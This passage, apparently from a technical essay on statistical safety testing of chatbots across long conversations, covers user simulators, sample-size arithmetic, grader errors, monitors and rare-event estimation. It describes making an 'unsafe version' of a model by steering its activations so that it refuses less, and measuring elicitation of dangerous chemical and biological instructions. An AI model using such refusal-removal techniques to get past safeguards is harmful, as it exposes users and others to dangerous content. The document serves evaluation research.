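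Nubank also used the simulator to choose changes for live tests. It screened 29 configurations of a newer agent in over 16,000 simulated conversations and picked one based on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model. In a live test, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. This is good evidence that simulation can find worthwhile candidates. But because the live test included only the chosen configuration, it can't show how many good ones were screened out.

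### Why good rankings can come with wrong rates

An error that affects all versions equally doesn't change their ranking. If simulated customers explain themselves so well that every version's measured failure rate is ten percentage points too low, the versions are still ranked correctly.

There is plenty of evidence that simulated users distort the rates. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that overly cooperative simulated users raised agents' success rates above those with real people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Zhou and colleagues also found that, of six simulators, the one that ranked agents best, from *SimulatorArena*, was less faithful to real users than three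 others, as measured by how well each preserved the user's goal, requirements and manner.

A simulator can also rank versions correctly overall but be badly wrong about the long conversations it never reaches. In an invented example, 99.5% of real conversations last 3 turns and 0.5% last 50. Version A fails on 1 in 1,000 turns up to turn 8 and on 1 in 100 after that. Version B fails on 2 in 1,000 turns throughout.

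| Conversations | Version A fails | Version B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 8 turns | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| All real conversations | 0.47% | 0.64% |
| Real conversations of 50 turns | 35% | 9.5% |

A ranks higher both in the simulator and in the overall figures from real use. But A is nearly four times as likely to fail in a long conversation, and anyone who checked only the ranking would miss this and conclude that the simulator works. Weighting can correct the mix of lengths among the conversations a simulator produces. In the Nubank data, each simulated conversation of one or two turns would count about 2.2 times. But weighting can't make up for missing conversations of more than eight turns, so a tester has to validate the rates separately in each length stratum.

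### Benchmark questions rewritten as conversations

In *Deval*, Burden and Petrova give good reason to doubt that testers can avoid simulation by applying a standard correction to scores from short tests. They rewrote items from 14 benchmarks as multi-turn conversations that resemble real use, keeping the answer the grader looks for. They then gave 22 models both forms, with 250 items per benchmark.

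Accuracy fell on most benchmarks, by as much as 35 percentage points for the median model on tests of common sense. A measure of sycophancy rose by up to 57 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused less often on XSTest, which tests for needless refusals, and more often on HarmBench, which contains harmful requests. A tester who lowered every short-test score by the same amount would get the direction of some of these changes wrong.

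Burden and Petrova attribute the shifts to models recognising the bare format of a test question. That is plausible, since the rewritten items were less recognisable as tests to a panel of models on all but one benchmark. But the rewriting also turns one message into several, and models do worse when a task arrives in pieces, even if nothing else changes. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the conversations with equally realistic single messages.

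### Turn limits in current test suites

Developers already use multi-turn tests in release decisions. Anthropic reports single-turn and multi-turn results separately in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, and it added a multi-turn suite on election integrity for Opus 5. In multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic judged responses appropriate in 56% of scenarios for Claude Opus 4.1 and 86% for Opus 4.5. Such scores depend on the number of turns. If a single bad reply fails a conversation and the risk per turn is constant, doubling the length would lower the 86% score to 74%.

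According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes an "auditor" model that reads a short scenario, invents the user, simulates any tools and talks to the tested model. A third model then scores the transcript. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation when the tested model resists. This helps find failures, but it can remove a refusal from the context, so testers studying persistence should turn this feature off.

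Petri has a default limit of 30 turns, which Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* defines as auditor turns per scenario. Petri Bloom, a related tool that tests one chosen behaviour in more depth, has a default of 15, according to Meridian Labs. Examples for general-purpose testing tools use even lower limits, with 5 in Strands Agents' *User Simulation* and 10 in Promptfoo's documentation.

| Tool or study | Limit |
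|---|---|
| Strands Agents | 5 turns (example) |
| Alcobaça and colleagues | 8 turns |
| Zhu and colleagues | 9 model replies |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 turns |
| Promptfoo | 10 turns (example) |
| Petri Bloom | 15 auditor turns (default) |
| Petri | 30 auditor turns (default) |
| Zhou and colleagues | 30 turns |

Evaluators can raise the tools' limits, but many will probably keep the defaults. In the five-stratum profile, a third of turns come after turn 10 and 14% come after turn 30. Even the limit of 30 was low for the longer sessions that Zhou and colleagues replayed, which had a median of 26 user turns and a 90th percentile of 65.

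### Human testers

The obvious alternative to simulating users is to pay people. Dou and colleagues paid 107 people $20 an hour for 909 conversations with nine models. Each maths conversation cost $5.33 and each writing conversation $6.50, compared with about $0.10 for a simulated one. At the same cost per turn, a 200-turn conversation with a person would cost roughly $140 to $190. A simulated one would cost about $2 if the cost rose in proportion to the number of turns. But because the models reread the whole conversation at every turn, the cost could rise with the square of the number of turns, to around $50.

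Human testers write like people, but they aren't necessarily realistic users. Testers paid by the hour have a reason to keep talking, and developers can't hire someone to be in a real crisis. Testers also disagree. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same model, they rated the interaction differently in 78.5% of cases. For most developers, the best use of a limited budget is probably to have people hold a few hundred conversations with the model, including some very long ones, and to check the simulator against those conversations.

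### Checks before trusting a simulator

A tester should run the simulator with the old model first, because its real conversations are available for comparison.

The first figures to compare between simulated and real conversations are the median and high percentiles of length, overall and by subject. The share of simulated conversations that hit the limit should also be close to zero. Nubank's simulator would fail both checks, the first at the median. Lengths can also match for the wrong reason. Zhou and colleagues planted ten faults in a simulator, one of which made users stop too early. Because the original simulator talked for longer than real users, this fault made its lengths look more realistic. Scoring methods from four earlier studies detected at most six of the ten faults.

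The tester therefore needs to check separately when simulated users leave. The tester can cut off real conversations after a model reply and ask the simulated user whether to continue. If 300 of 1,000 real users left at that point, about 300 simulated users should leave too, and after the same kinds of reply. A simulator that ends conversations at random might match the total but miss the users who leave after a refusal.

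The tester can compare the shares of real and simulated users who try again after a first, second and third refusal. Small differences compound with each refusal. If 40% of real users and 60% of simulated ones try again each time, 6% of the real users and 22% of the simulated ones will try again a third time.

Huang (2026) ran a similar test for disagreement in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, comparing real and simulated replies to the same *WildChat* conversations. Real users pushed back more often after the assistant challenged their position than after it agreed (20.5% versus 8.2%). One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Another GPT-based simulator and two Claude ones were close to real users, so a tester has to check each simulator separately.

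The first simulator's pushback depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant wrongly agreed with the user, the simulated user objected 58% of the time and real users only 12%. In a test for delusional spirals, the simulated user would keep interrupting the spiral, and the model would look much safer than it is.

Finally, people who know the service should try to tell real conversations from simulated ones. At Nubank, seven specialists read 50 of each, with the tool calls removed. They correctly identified 84% of the real conversations and 70% of the simulated ones, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. The readers should see both long and short conversations, because repetition or a drifting goal may become obvious only after many turns. A simulator can pass this test and still produce users who are too easily satisfied. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples,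 a simulated user asked for a logo and a banner, received only instructions for making them elsewhere, and replied "that is perfect".

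## Calculating how many conversations to test

A simulator that passes these checks can produce as many conversations as the developer will pay for. The number needed depends mainly on how rare the failure is.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a model fails in a share *p* of conversations, and that the test conversations are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that *n* of them contain no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs

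(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, so

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

For a 99% chance, the 3 becomes 4.6. For a 95% chance of seeing at least ten failures, it becomes 15.7.

| True failure rate | 95% chance of at least one failure | 99% chance of at least one | 95% chance of at least ten |
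|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 1,570 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 15,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 157,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 1.57 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 15.7 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 157 million |

One failure proves that the model can fail, but it gives a very imprecise estimate of how often. If a tester sees one failure in 3,000 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 1 in 118,000 to 1 in 540.

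The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when the tester sees no failures. If all *n* conversations were clean, any failure rate above about 3/*n* would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that result. So after 3,000 clean conversations, the 95% upper bound is about 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show how much lower.

The upper bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n* after one failure and 6.3/*n* after two. But the tester should fix the number of conversations in advance, because extending the test after a failure gives the model a second chance to pass. If the tester plans for 3,000 conversations but extends the test to 4,700 after seeing one failure, a model that fails in exactly 1 in 1,000 conversations would pass 7.7% of the time instead of 5%.

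A test that allows no failures will also often reject a good model. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), written for suppliers to the European Space Agency, gives the number of runs needed for 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 runs: 4,602 with no failures, 6,635 with one, or 18,778 with nine. A system that fails at half that rate has only a 10% chance of completing 4,602 runs without a failure, but a 54% chance of completing 18,778 with no more than nine. Quadrupling the size of the test mostly reduces the developer's risk of rejecting a model that is good enough.

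### Testing only the long conversations

In the five-stratum profile, conversations of more than 100 turns make up 0.2% of conversations and 8% of turns. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of these long conversations contains a failure and that shorter ones never do. Then 1 in 500,000 conversations overall contains a failure.

| | Sampling all conversations at random | Testing only the longest stratum | Saving |
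|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations for a 95% chance of a failure | 1.5 million | 3,000 | 500-fold |
| Turns | 7.5 million | 600,000 | 12.5-fold |

The random sample can reveal the failure only through the roughly 3,000 long conversations it includes. The other 1,497,000 conversations use 92% of the turns and cannot reveal it. Testing only long conversations therefore takes 12.5 times fewer turns, which is the inverse of the stratum's 8% share of all turns. If a stratum had half of all turns, the reduction would be only twofold.

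The saving in money may be even smaller. If the cost of a conversation rises with the square of its length, the longest stratum accounts for about half the cost of the random sample, so testing it alone saves only about half the money. At the $2 to $50 estimated earlier for a simulated 200-turn conversation, 3,000 of them would cost $6,000 to $150,000. They would also provide no evidence about shorter conversations, which need their own tests.

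### From tolerated incidents to a test size

A developer may find it easier to say how many incidents a month would be acceptable than to choose a failure rate. If a service has *N* conversations a month and the developer will tolerate an average of *k* incidents, the acceptable rate is *k*/*N* and the number of clean test conversations is

*n* ≈ 3*N*/*k*

Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a month and the developer will tolerate ten cases of encouraging self-harm in that time. That is one in 10 million conversations, so the test needs three times that many, or 30 million conversations (150 million turns), with no such cases.

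If the developer has good evidence that the failure occurs only after turn 100, it can base the calculation on the service's 200,000 long conversations each month. Ten incidents among them is a rate of 1 in 20,000, so the test needs 60,000 conversations without a failure, or 12 million turns. This is still a very large test, but methods that make rare failures more likely and then correct for it can reduce the number of conversations needed.

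Aircraft regulators set their extreme targets in a similar way. One requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. A target that looks excessive for one flight or conversation can be reasonable when there are very many of them.

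### The smallest rate that OpenAI's study could detect

Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic at or above a rate of about 2.9 in 100,000 replies. After release, they checked a sample of about 700,000 replies and found none. Their threshold is much higher than the one the rule of three would give.

| Requirement | Expected occurrences in the sample | Rate per 100,000 replies |
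|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of at least one occurrence | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 95% chance of at least ten | 15.7 | 2.24 |
| 99.5% chance of at least ten | 20.0 | 2.86 |

First, they assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times. Second, they allowed for up to ten new behaviours and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, so they limited the chance of missing each one to 0.5%.

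The calculation also assumes that the audit catches every behaviour that occurs at least ten times. If it detected only half of the occurrences and still needed to detect ten, the threshold would double to 5.7 in 100,000. A replay before release would normally have a higher threshold too, because it uses fewer conversations. With the roughly 200,000 available from GPT-5.2, the same rule gives 10 in 100,000.

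A failure can be common in long conversations even when its rate per turn is low. In the five-stratum profile, 100,000 turns come from 20,000 conversations, of which only 40 have more than 100 turns. If a fault occurred only in conversations of that length and produced one bad turn in each conversation it affected, it could affect about 1 in 14 of them and still stay below 2.9 bad turns in 100,000. On the service with 100 million conversations a month, it would affect around 14,000 conversations a month, and an audit that found nothing new would be no evidence against it.

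For very rare failures, the sample is too small at any conversation length. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one.

### Turns in one conversation are not independent

Running 3,000 conversations of 200 turns gives a tester far fewer than 600,000 independent trials. After one bad reply, the next is more likely to be bad too, because the first is still in the context and the user is probably still on the same subject.

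Strigini and Littlewood describe similar bursts of failures in control software. A first failure can corrupt the program's stored data, or it can mean that the inputs have moved into a range the program handles badly. They warn that treating such runs as independent makes a system look more reliable than it is.

Statisticians measure the effect of such clustering with the *design effect*:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

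Here *m* is the number of turns graded in each conversation, and *ρ* (the *intraclass correlation*) measures how alike those turns are. When failures are rare, *ρ* is roughly the chance that if one turn is a failure, another turn picked at random from the same conversation is too. Dividing the number of turns by the design effect gives the number of independent turns that would provide about as much information.

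| *ρ* | Design effect | Equivalent independent turns | Upper bound per 100,000 turns if none fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 600,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 2.99 | 201,000 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 20.9 | 28,700 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 200 | 3,000 | 100 |

The bounds in the middle rows are approximate, because the design effect describes the uncertainty of an average rather than the chance of seeing no failures. They still show how much the bound can depend on *ρ*, which the tester has to estimate from failures of an earlier model.

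Each additional turn in a conversation adds less information than the one before. A conversation of any length gives no more information than 1/*ρ* independent turns, which is ten turns if *ρ* is 0.1. A tester who wants a precise failure rate per turn should therefore run more conversations before grading more turns in each. Testers still need long conversations to test behavior at late turns, such as turn 150.

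The easiest solution is to count each conversation as one trial. Three thousand conversations without a failure then give an upper bound of 1 failure in 1,000 conversations, whatever the value of *ρ*. Strigini and Littlewood similarly recommend counting a whole spacecraft mission as one trial if the first failure can end the mission.

Conversations can be clustered too. Suppose the tester writes 100 scenarios and runs each 30 times. If *ρ* between runs of the same scenario is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the 3,000 conversations give about as much information as 440 independent ones. The upper bound after a clean test rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 150. Writing 3,000 scenarios and running each once would be better, provided the scenarios really differ.

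### When false alarms outnumber failures

The calculations so far assume a perfect grader. Suppose the grader wrongly flags one harmless turn in 10,000, which would be very good for most tasks. Over 200 turns, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9999^200, or about 2%. In the test of 3,000 long conversations, the grader would flag about 60 that contain no failure and at most three that do, or about 20 false alarms for each real failure.

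The random sample would be much worse. Its 7.5 million turns would produce about 750 false alarms and three real failures.

Subtracting the expected number of false alarms doesn't solve the problem, because the actual number varies by chance. Even if the tester knew the false-alarm rate exactly, they would need more than 200,000 long conversations to have a 95% chance of distinguishing a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one that never fails. With a perfect grader, 3,000 would be enough.

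False alarms also make changes look smaller. If a behaviour quadruples from 2 to 8 in 100,000 replies, and the grader raises 10 false alarms in 100,000, the measured rate rises only from 12 to 18. Some of the rates that Williams and colleagues measured in GPT-5.4's real traffic were only about 5 in 100,000. Rates this low are unreliable unless the grader's false-alarm rate is far below 10 in 100,000. Williams and colleagues validated their graders but acknowledge that these may be imperfect.

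#### A second review

The practical remedy is to have people, or a slower and more careful model, review every flagged conversation. In the example, reading about 60 conversations at 20 minutes each would take about 20 hours. If the reviewers wrongly confirm one false alarm in a hundred, fewer than one false alarm would remain on average, compared with about three real failures.

The second review can't recover failures that the first grader missed, so the first grader should flag too much rather than too little. Strigini and Littlewood account for missed failures by multiplying the failure rate by the share that the grader catches, which they call its coverage. If that share is *c*, the test size becomes

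*n* ≈ 3/(*cp*)

If the first grader catches 90% of failures and reviewers confirm 90% of those, *c* is 0.81. The tester needs about 3,700 long conversations instead of 3,000, a modest increase that depends on knowing *c*.

To estimate what share of failures goes undetected, a tester can plant known failures in test conversations, some early and some late, and count how many the whole process finds. This works better than reading conversations that the grader didn't flag. Even if 300 of those are clean, the upper bound on missed failures is still 1 in 100 conversations, ten times the rate that the test is supposed to detect. If the process finds 20 out of 20 planted failures, the tester can be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of failures like those. Failures that nobody thought to plant may be harder to catch.

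### What testing alone can establish

In the early 1990s, software researchers used much the same arithmetic to argue that testing could not prove the most critical software safe. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, a tester would have to run one copy for about 1.14 million years to see one failure, or 10,000 copies at once for 114 years.

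Butler and Finelli describe one exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in real use but can be tested quickly. A system with one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Chatbots are closer to this exception than flight controls are. A real conversation may last for weeks, but a simulation can skip the time the user spends away. If a simulated 200-turn conversation takes an hour, a developer could run 60,000 of them on 1,000 parallel copies in 60 hours. However, Butler and Finelli point out that judging an output can take much longer than producing it.

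In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their earlier paper and say that faster computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible, so doubts about the test software and the grading matter more. For chatbots, the main doubt would be about the simulated user. If there is a 5% chance that the simulator never produces the kind of conversation in which the model fails, running another ten million conversations would not reduce that chance.

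An error in the operational profile matters more as the target becomes stricter. For example, a test might leave out a kind of conversation that always fails and makes up 1 in 100,000 of the total. The omission barely affects a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 conversations, but it makes a claim of fewer than 1 in a million wrong by at least a factor of ten.

Ordinary testing is still useful. Strigini and Littlewood mention a software fault that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch and had more than a 1 in 100 chance of appearing on any mission. By the rule of three, 300 realistic trials would have had at least a 95% chance of finding it.

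#### Combining safeguards

A developer might try to avoid enormous tests by adding a separate monitor, but would then need to know how often the monitor misses the failures that this model actually produces. If the model fails in 1 in 1,000 long conversations and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of those failures, then 1 in 100,000 long conversations will contain an undetected failure. A miss rate measured on other failures may be too low, because the conversations that confuse the model may also confuse the monitor.

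Butler and Finelli describe an old experiment that supports this concern. Researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder for every version.

To show that the monitor misses no more than 1 in 100 failures, the tester would need to try it on about 300 real failures and see no misses. Collecting those failures takes about 300,000 long conversations, the same number needed to test the model and monitor together. The monitor may still be well worth having, but it doesn't make the 1 in 100,000 rate easier to demonstrate.

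#### What to expect after a clean test

An upper bound on the failure rate doesn't directly answer a question that many developers care about, which is whether a failure will happen next month. Littlewood and Strigini answer it with *Bayesian* statistics, which start from a prior belief about the failure rate and update it with the test results. For someone who starts with no opinion about the rate, the chance of getting through *t* further hours of use without a failure, after *t*₀ hours without one, is

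*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The chance of getting through another *t*₀ hours is therefore 50%. The same formula is approximately right for a count of conversations. After 3,000 clean long conversations, the chance that the next 200,000 are also clean is 3,000/203,000, or about 1.5%. To be 95% sure of a month without a failure, the invented service would need 3.8 million clean test conversations, as many long conversations as it handles in 19 months.

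A test of 3,000 conversations is quite likely to produce no failures even if the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the service would have about 20 failures a month.

A more favourable prior raises the estimated chance of a clean month, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. Suppose a developer's experience with earlier models is worth 30,000 clean conversations. The chance of a clean month is then 30,000/230,000, or 13%, before any testing, and 14% after 3,000 clean tests.

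It's also debatable how much credit a new model should get for its predecessor's record. Strigini and Littlewood note that in some safety-critical work, such as nuclear power, assessors treat any changed program as a new one and start the count again. Retraining changes far more than a typical software repair. A record of good releases is not very strong evidence either. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after *n* successes in *n* attempts, someone who started with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successful releases, that probability would be 90%.

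In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the part of their prior belief that they can defend and assumes the worst about the rest. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied a version of this method to self-driving cars, for which road testing alone would require an infeasible number of miles.

Suppose a chatbot's developer is 90% sure, before testing, that fewer than 1 in 100,000 long conversations fail. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of its belief is in rates just above the limit of 1 in 1,000, where a test with no failures is most likely to mislead. The developer would then need about 750 conversations without a failure to be 95% sure that the true rate is below the limit. A developer who starts only 50% sure would need about 2,970, almost the same as under the rule of three. The method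 therefore saves a lot of testing only if the developer can justify the 90%.

Another option is to build confidence from limited use. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) worked out the mathematics for reaching moderate confidence that self-driving cars will be unlikely to have accidents in the early phases of operation. If the invented chatbot service gave a new model to 1% of its users for a month, it would get about 2,000 long conversations with real rather than simulated users. If none of them contained a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 670. But any failure during that month would affect a real person, and the developer would still need a grader that could find it.

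## Finding rare failures with fewer tests

A developer who can't run 60,000 long conversations can try to learn more from each one. The four main methods are testing some classes of conversation more heavily than others, drawing risky conversations more often, extrapolating from the largest risks measured, and branching from conversations that have already started to go wrong. Each relies on an assumption that can fail without any sign in the results.

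### Stratified sampling with reweighting

The tester samples each length stratum separately, then combines the failure rates using the shares in the operational profile, as before. The shares correct for any oversampling, so the tester is free to choose *n*, the number of conversations tested in each stratum. If failures are rare and the cost of a conversation is proportional to its average number of turns *c*, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from making each *n* proportional to

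*W* √(*p*/*c*)

where *W* is the stratum's share of real conversations and *p* is its failure rate. Since *p*/*c* is the number of failures per turn, the best test size depends on the stratum's share and the square root of its failures per turn. The next table applies this to the five-stratum profile, with invented failure rates and a test of 100,000 conversations.

| Length in turns | Share of real use | Failures per million conversations | Failures per million turns | Best share of the test | Conversations tested | Expected failures |
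|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 60% | 1 | 0.7 | 45.7% | 45,700 | 0.05 |
| 3–10 | 30% | 10 | 2.0 | 38.3% | 38,300 | 0.38 |
| 11–30 | 8% | 50 | 2.9 | 12.4% | 12,400 | 0.62 |
| 31–100 | 1.8% | 200 | 4.0 | 3.2% | 3,200 | 0.65 |
| More than 100 | 0.2% | 1,000 | 5.0 | 0.4% | 400 | 0.40 |

The best allocation gives the longest stratum only twice its natural share, although its conversations fail 1,000 times as often as the shortest ones. They are also 143 times as long, so they produce only seven times as many failures per turn. This allocation needs about 6% fewer turns than random sampling for the same precision. The reduction was 12.5-fold in the earlier example because only the longest conversations failed.

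The longest stratum's share of the test depends heavily on how cost is assumed to vary with conversation length. It would be 2.6% if every conversation cost the same, but less than 0.05%, a quarter of its natural share, if cost rose with the square of length.

This allocation is a poor way to find out whether long conversations fail at all. With only 400 of them, the chance of seeing even one failure is about 33%. A 95% chance requires the 3,000 long conversations calculated earlier, which would use nearly as many turns as the whole test of 100,000 conversations. If long conversations remained 0.4% of the test, it would need about 740,000 conversations to include 3,000 long ones. A developer should therefore set separate budgets for estimating the overall rate and for detecting failures in long conversations.

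The method assumes that the shares are right and that the conversations tested in each stratum resemble the real ones. It also needs enough failures in each stratum. In two out of three tests of this size, the longest stratum would show no failures, so its contribution to the estimate and its calculated margin of error would both be zero. A single failure there would add 5 per million to the estimated overall rate, although the stratum's true contribution is 2 per million. The tester should report an upper bound instead of zero for any stratum without observed failures.

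### Importance sampling

With *importance sampling*, a tester can oversample anything that makes failure more likely, not just length. The test draws risky conversations more often than they occur in real use, and the tester divides each failure by that increase. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of conversation *x* in real use and *Q*(*x*) its probability in the test, the estimate from *n* conversations is

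(1/*n*) Σ [*P*(*x*ᵢ)/*Q*(*x*ᵢ)] *f*(*x*ᵢ)

where *f* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one risky kind of conversation makes up 1 in 10,000 real conversations and 1 in 10 test conversations. Each failure in a test conversation of this kind then counts as one-thousandth of a failure when estimating the real failure rate. If 20 such failures occur in 10,000 test conversations, they add 2 in a million to the estimated rate. Random sampling from real use would need about 10 million conversations to produce as many failures.

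This assumes that the test gives a reasonable probability to every way of failing. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls the opposite case under-coverage and warns that it can make the weights extremely large. Suppose that another kind of failure occurs in 1 in a million real conversations but only 1 in 100 million test conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations would miss it 9,999 times out of 10,000, and the estimate would be too low with no warning. The other time, the test would find one such failure, which would count as 100 failures and raise the estimated rate by one percentage point, 10,000 times too much.

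#### Changing the input

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on transformers with one, two and four layers. Their inputs were random strings of 21 to 34 tokens, such as hexadecimal digits or English words. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

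One version changed the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token raised the target's score. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could also find tokens that mattered in combination. Both clearly beat random sampling. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

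Both versions have to find inputs that make the model fail. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that hash as zero, yet the probability is easy to calculate because the output is effectively random.

They also tested a method that doesn't need a failing input. It splits each reading of the model's internal activity into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 readings into more than four billion artificial ones. The method did worse than importance sampling but better than random sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the method treats the two parts as independent, which can bias the estimate.

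#### Changing the model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) kept the input fixed and changed the model. They first showed that testing one reply per request can miss many failures. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely reply to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the replies were harmful. When it replied to each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

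To find rare harmful replies sooner, researchers made an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity that made refusals less likely. They could also blend its word probabilities with the original model's, or let the original take over after the first few tokens. They weighted each harmful reply by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the unsafe version's. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies to match the estimates from ordinary sampling, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

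The estimated chance of a harmful reply depended heavily on how a request was worded. For Phi-4 and a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate was 5 in a trillion. With the riskiest of 25 rewordings, it was 1.5 in 1,000. Nobody could check the smaller figure by ordinary sampling, but the gap between the two shows that an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the rate across users.

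Angell and colleagues tested only single requests. For conversations, they propose multiplying the ratios from all the turns:

[*P*(reply 1)/*Q*(reply 1)] × [*P*(reply 2)/*Q*(reply 2)] × … × [*P*(reply *n*)/*Q*(reply *n*)]

Each probability depends on everything earlier in the conversation. The probabilities of the user's messages cancel because the same simulated user writes them for both models.

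Multiplying many ratios can make the weights very uneven. Suppose the unsafe version flatters the user in 20% of replies, the original does so in 10%, and they are otherwise identical. A flattering reply then has a ratio of 0.5 and any other reply a ratio of 1.125. Measured by effective sample size, a standard measure, the uneven weights waste about 6% of the data after one turn and 45% after ten. After 200 turns, about 184,000 weighted conversations would be equivalent to one ordinary conversation. The method could still work if the failures came mostly after many flattering replies, since those conversations would all have small weights. Otherwise the tester should use the unsafe version for only a few turns; five would waste about 26% of the data.

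### Extrapolating from the largest risks

A tester can measure how close each request comes to causing a rare failure, even if no failure occurs during the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a request's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A request that gets 100 safe replies may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000. The researchers use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger set of requests.

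The justification comes from *extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the extreme end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and let *S*(ψ) be the share of requests that score higher than ψ. Under their assumption, the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

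log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting *S* to 1/*n* then gives the score that only one request in *n* exceeds:

ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

In practice, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent of the risk by the same factor. In this made-up example, the exponent falls from 4 to 3 within a test of 1,000 requests, so the factor is 0.75.

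| Share of requests with a higher risk | Exponent | Risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.25 | 1 in 178 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.69 | 1 in 49 | Forecast |

For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers measured the chance that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku or their base models would produce one specific sentence of instructions. They then applied the extreme-value method to 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Its average error was about 50-fold, compared with about 250-fold for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method underestimated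 the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

The forecasts were much better in a smaller test with whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. For this test, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each request and counted those that contained a telltale keyword.

Because the line depends on only ten values, a few unusual requests can move it a lot. Jones and colleagues also drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, and didn't study what happens when use changes.

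#### When long conversations fail differently

The straight line extends the trend in the ten riskiest cases, so if nearly all of them are short conversations, the forecast describes how short conversations fail.

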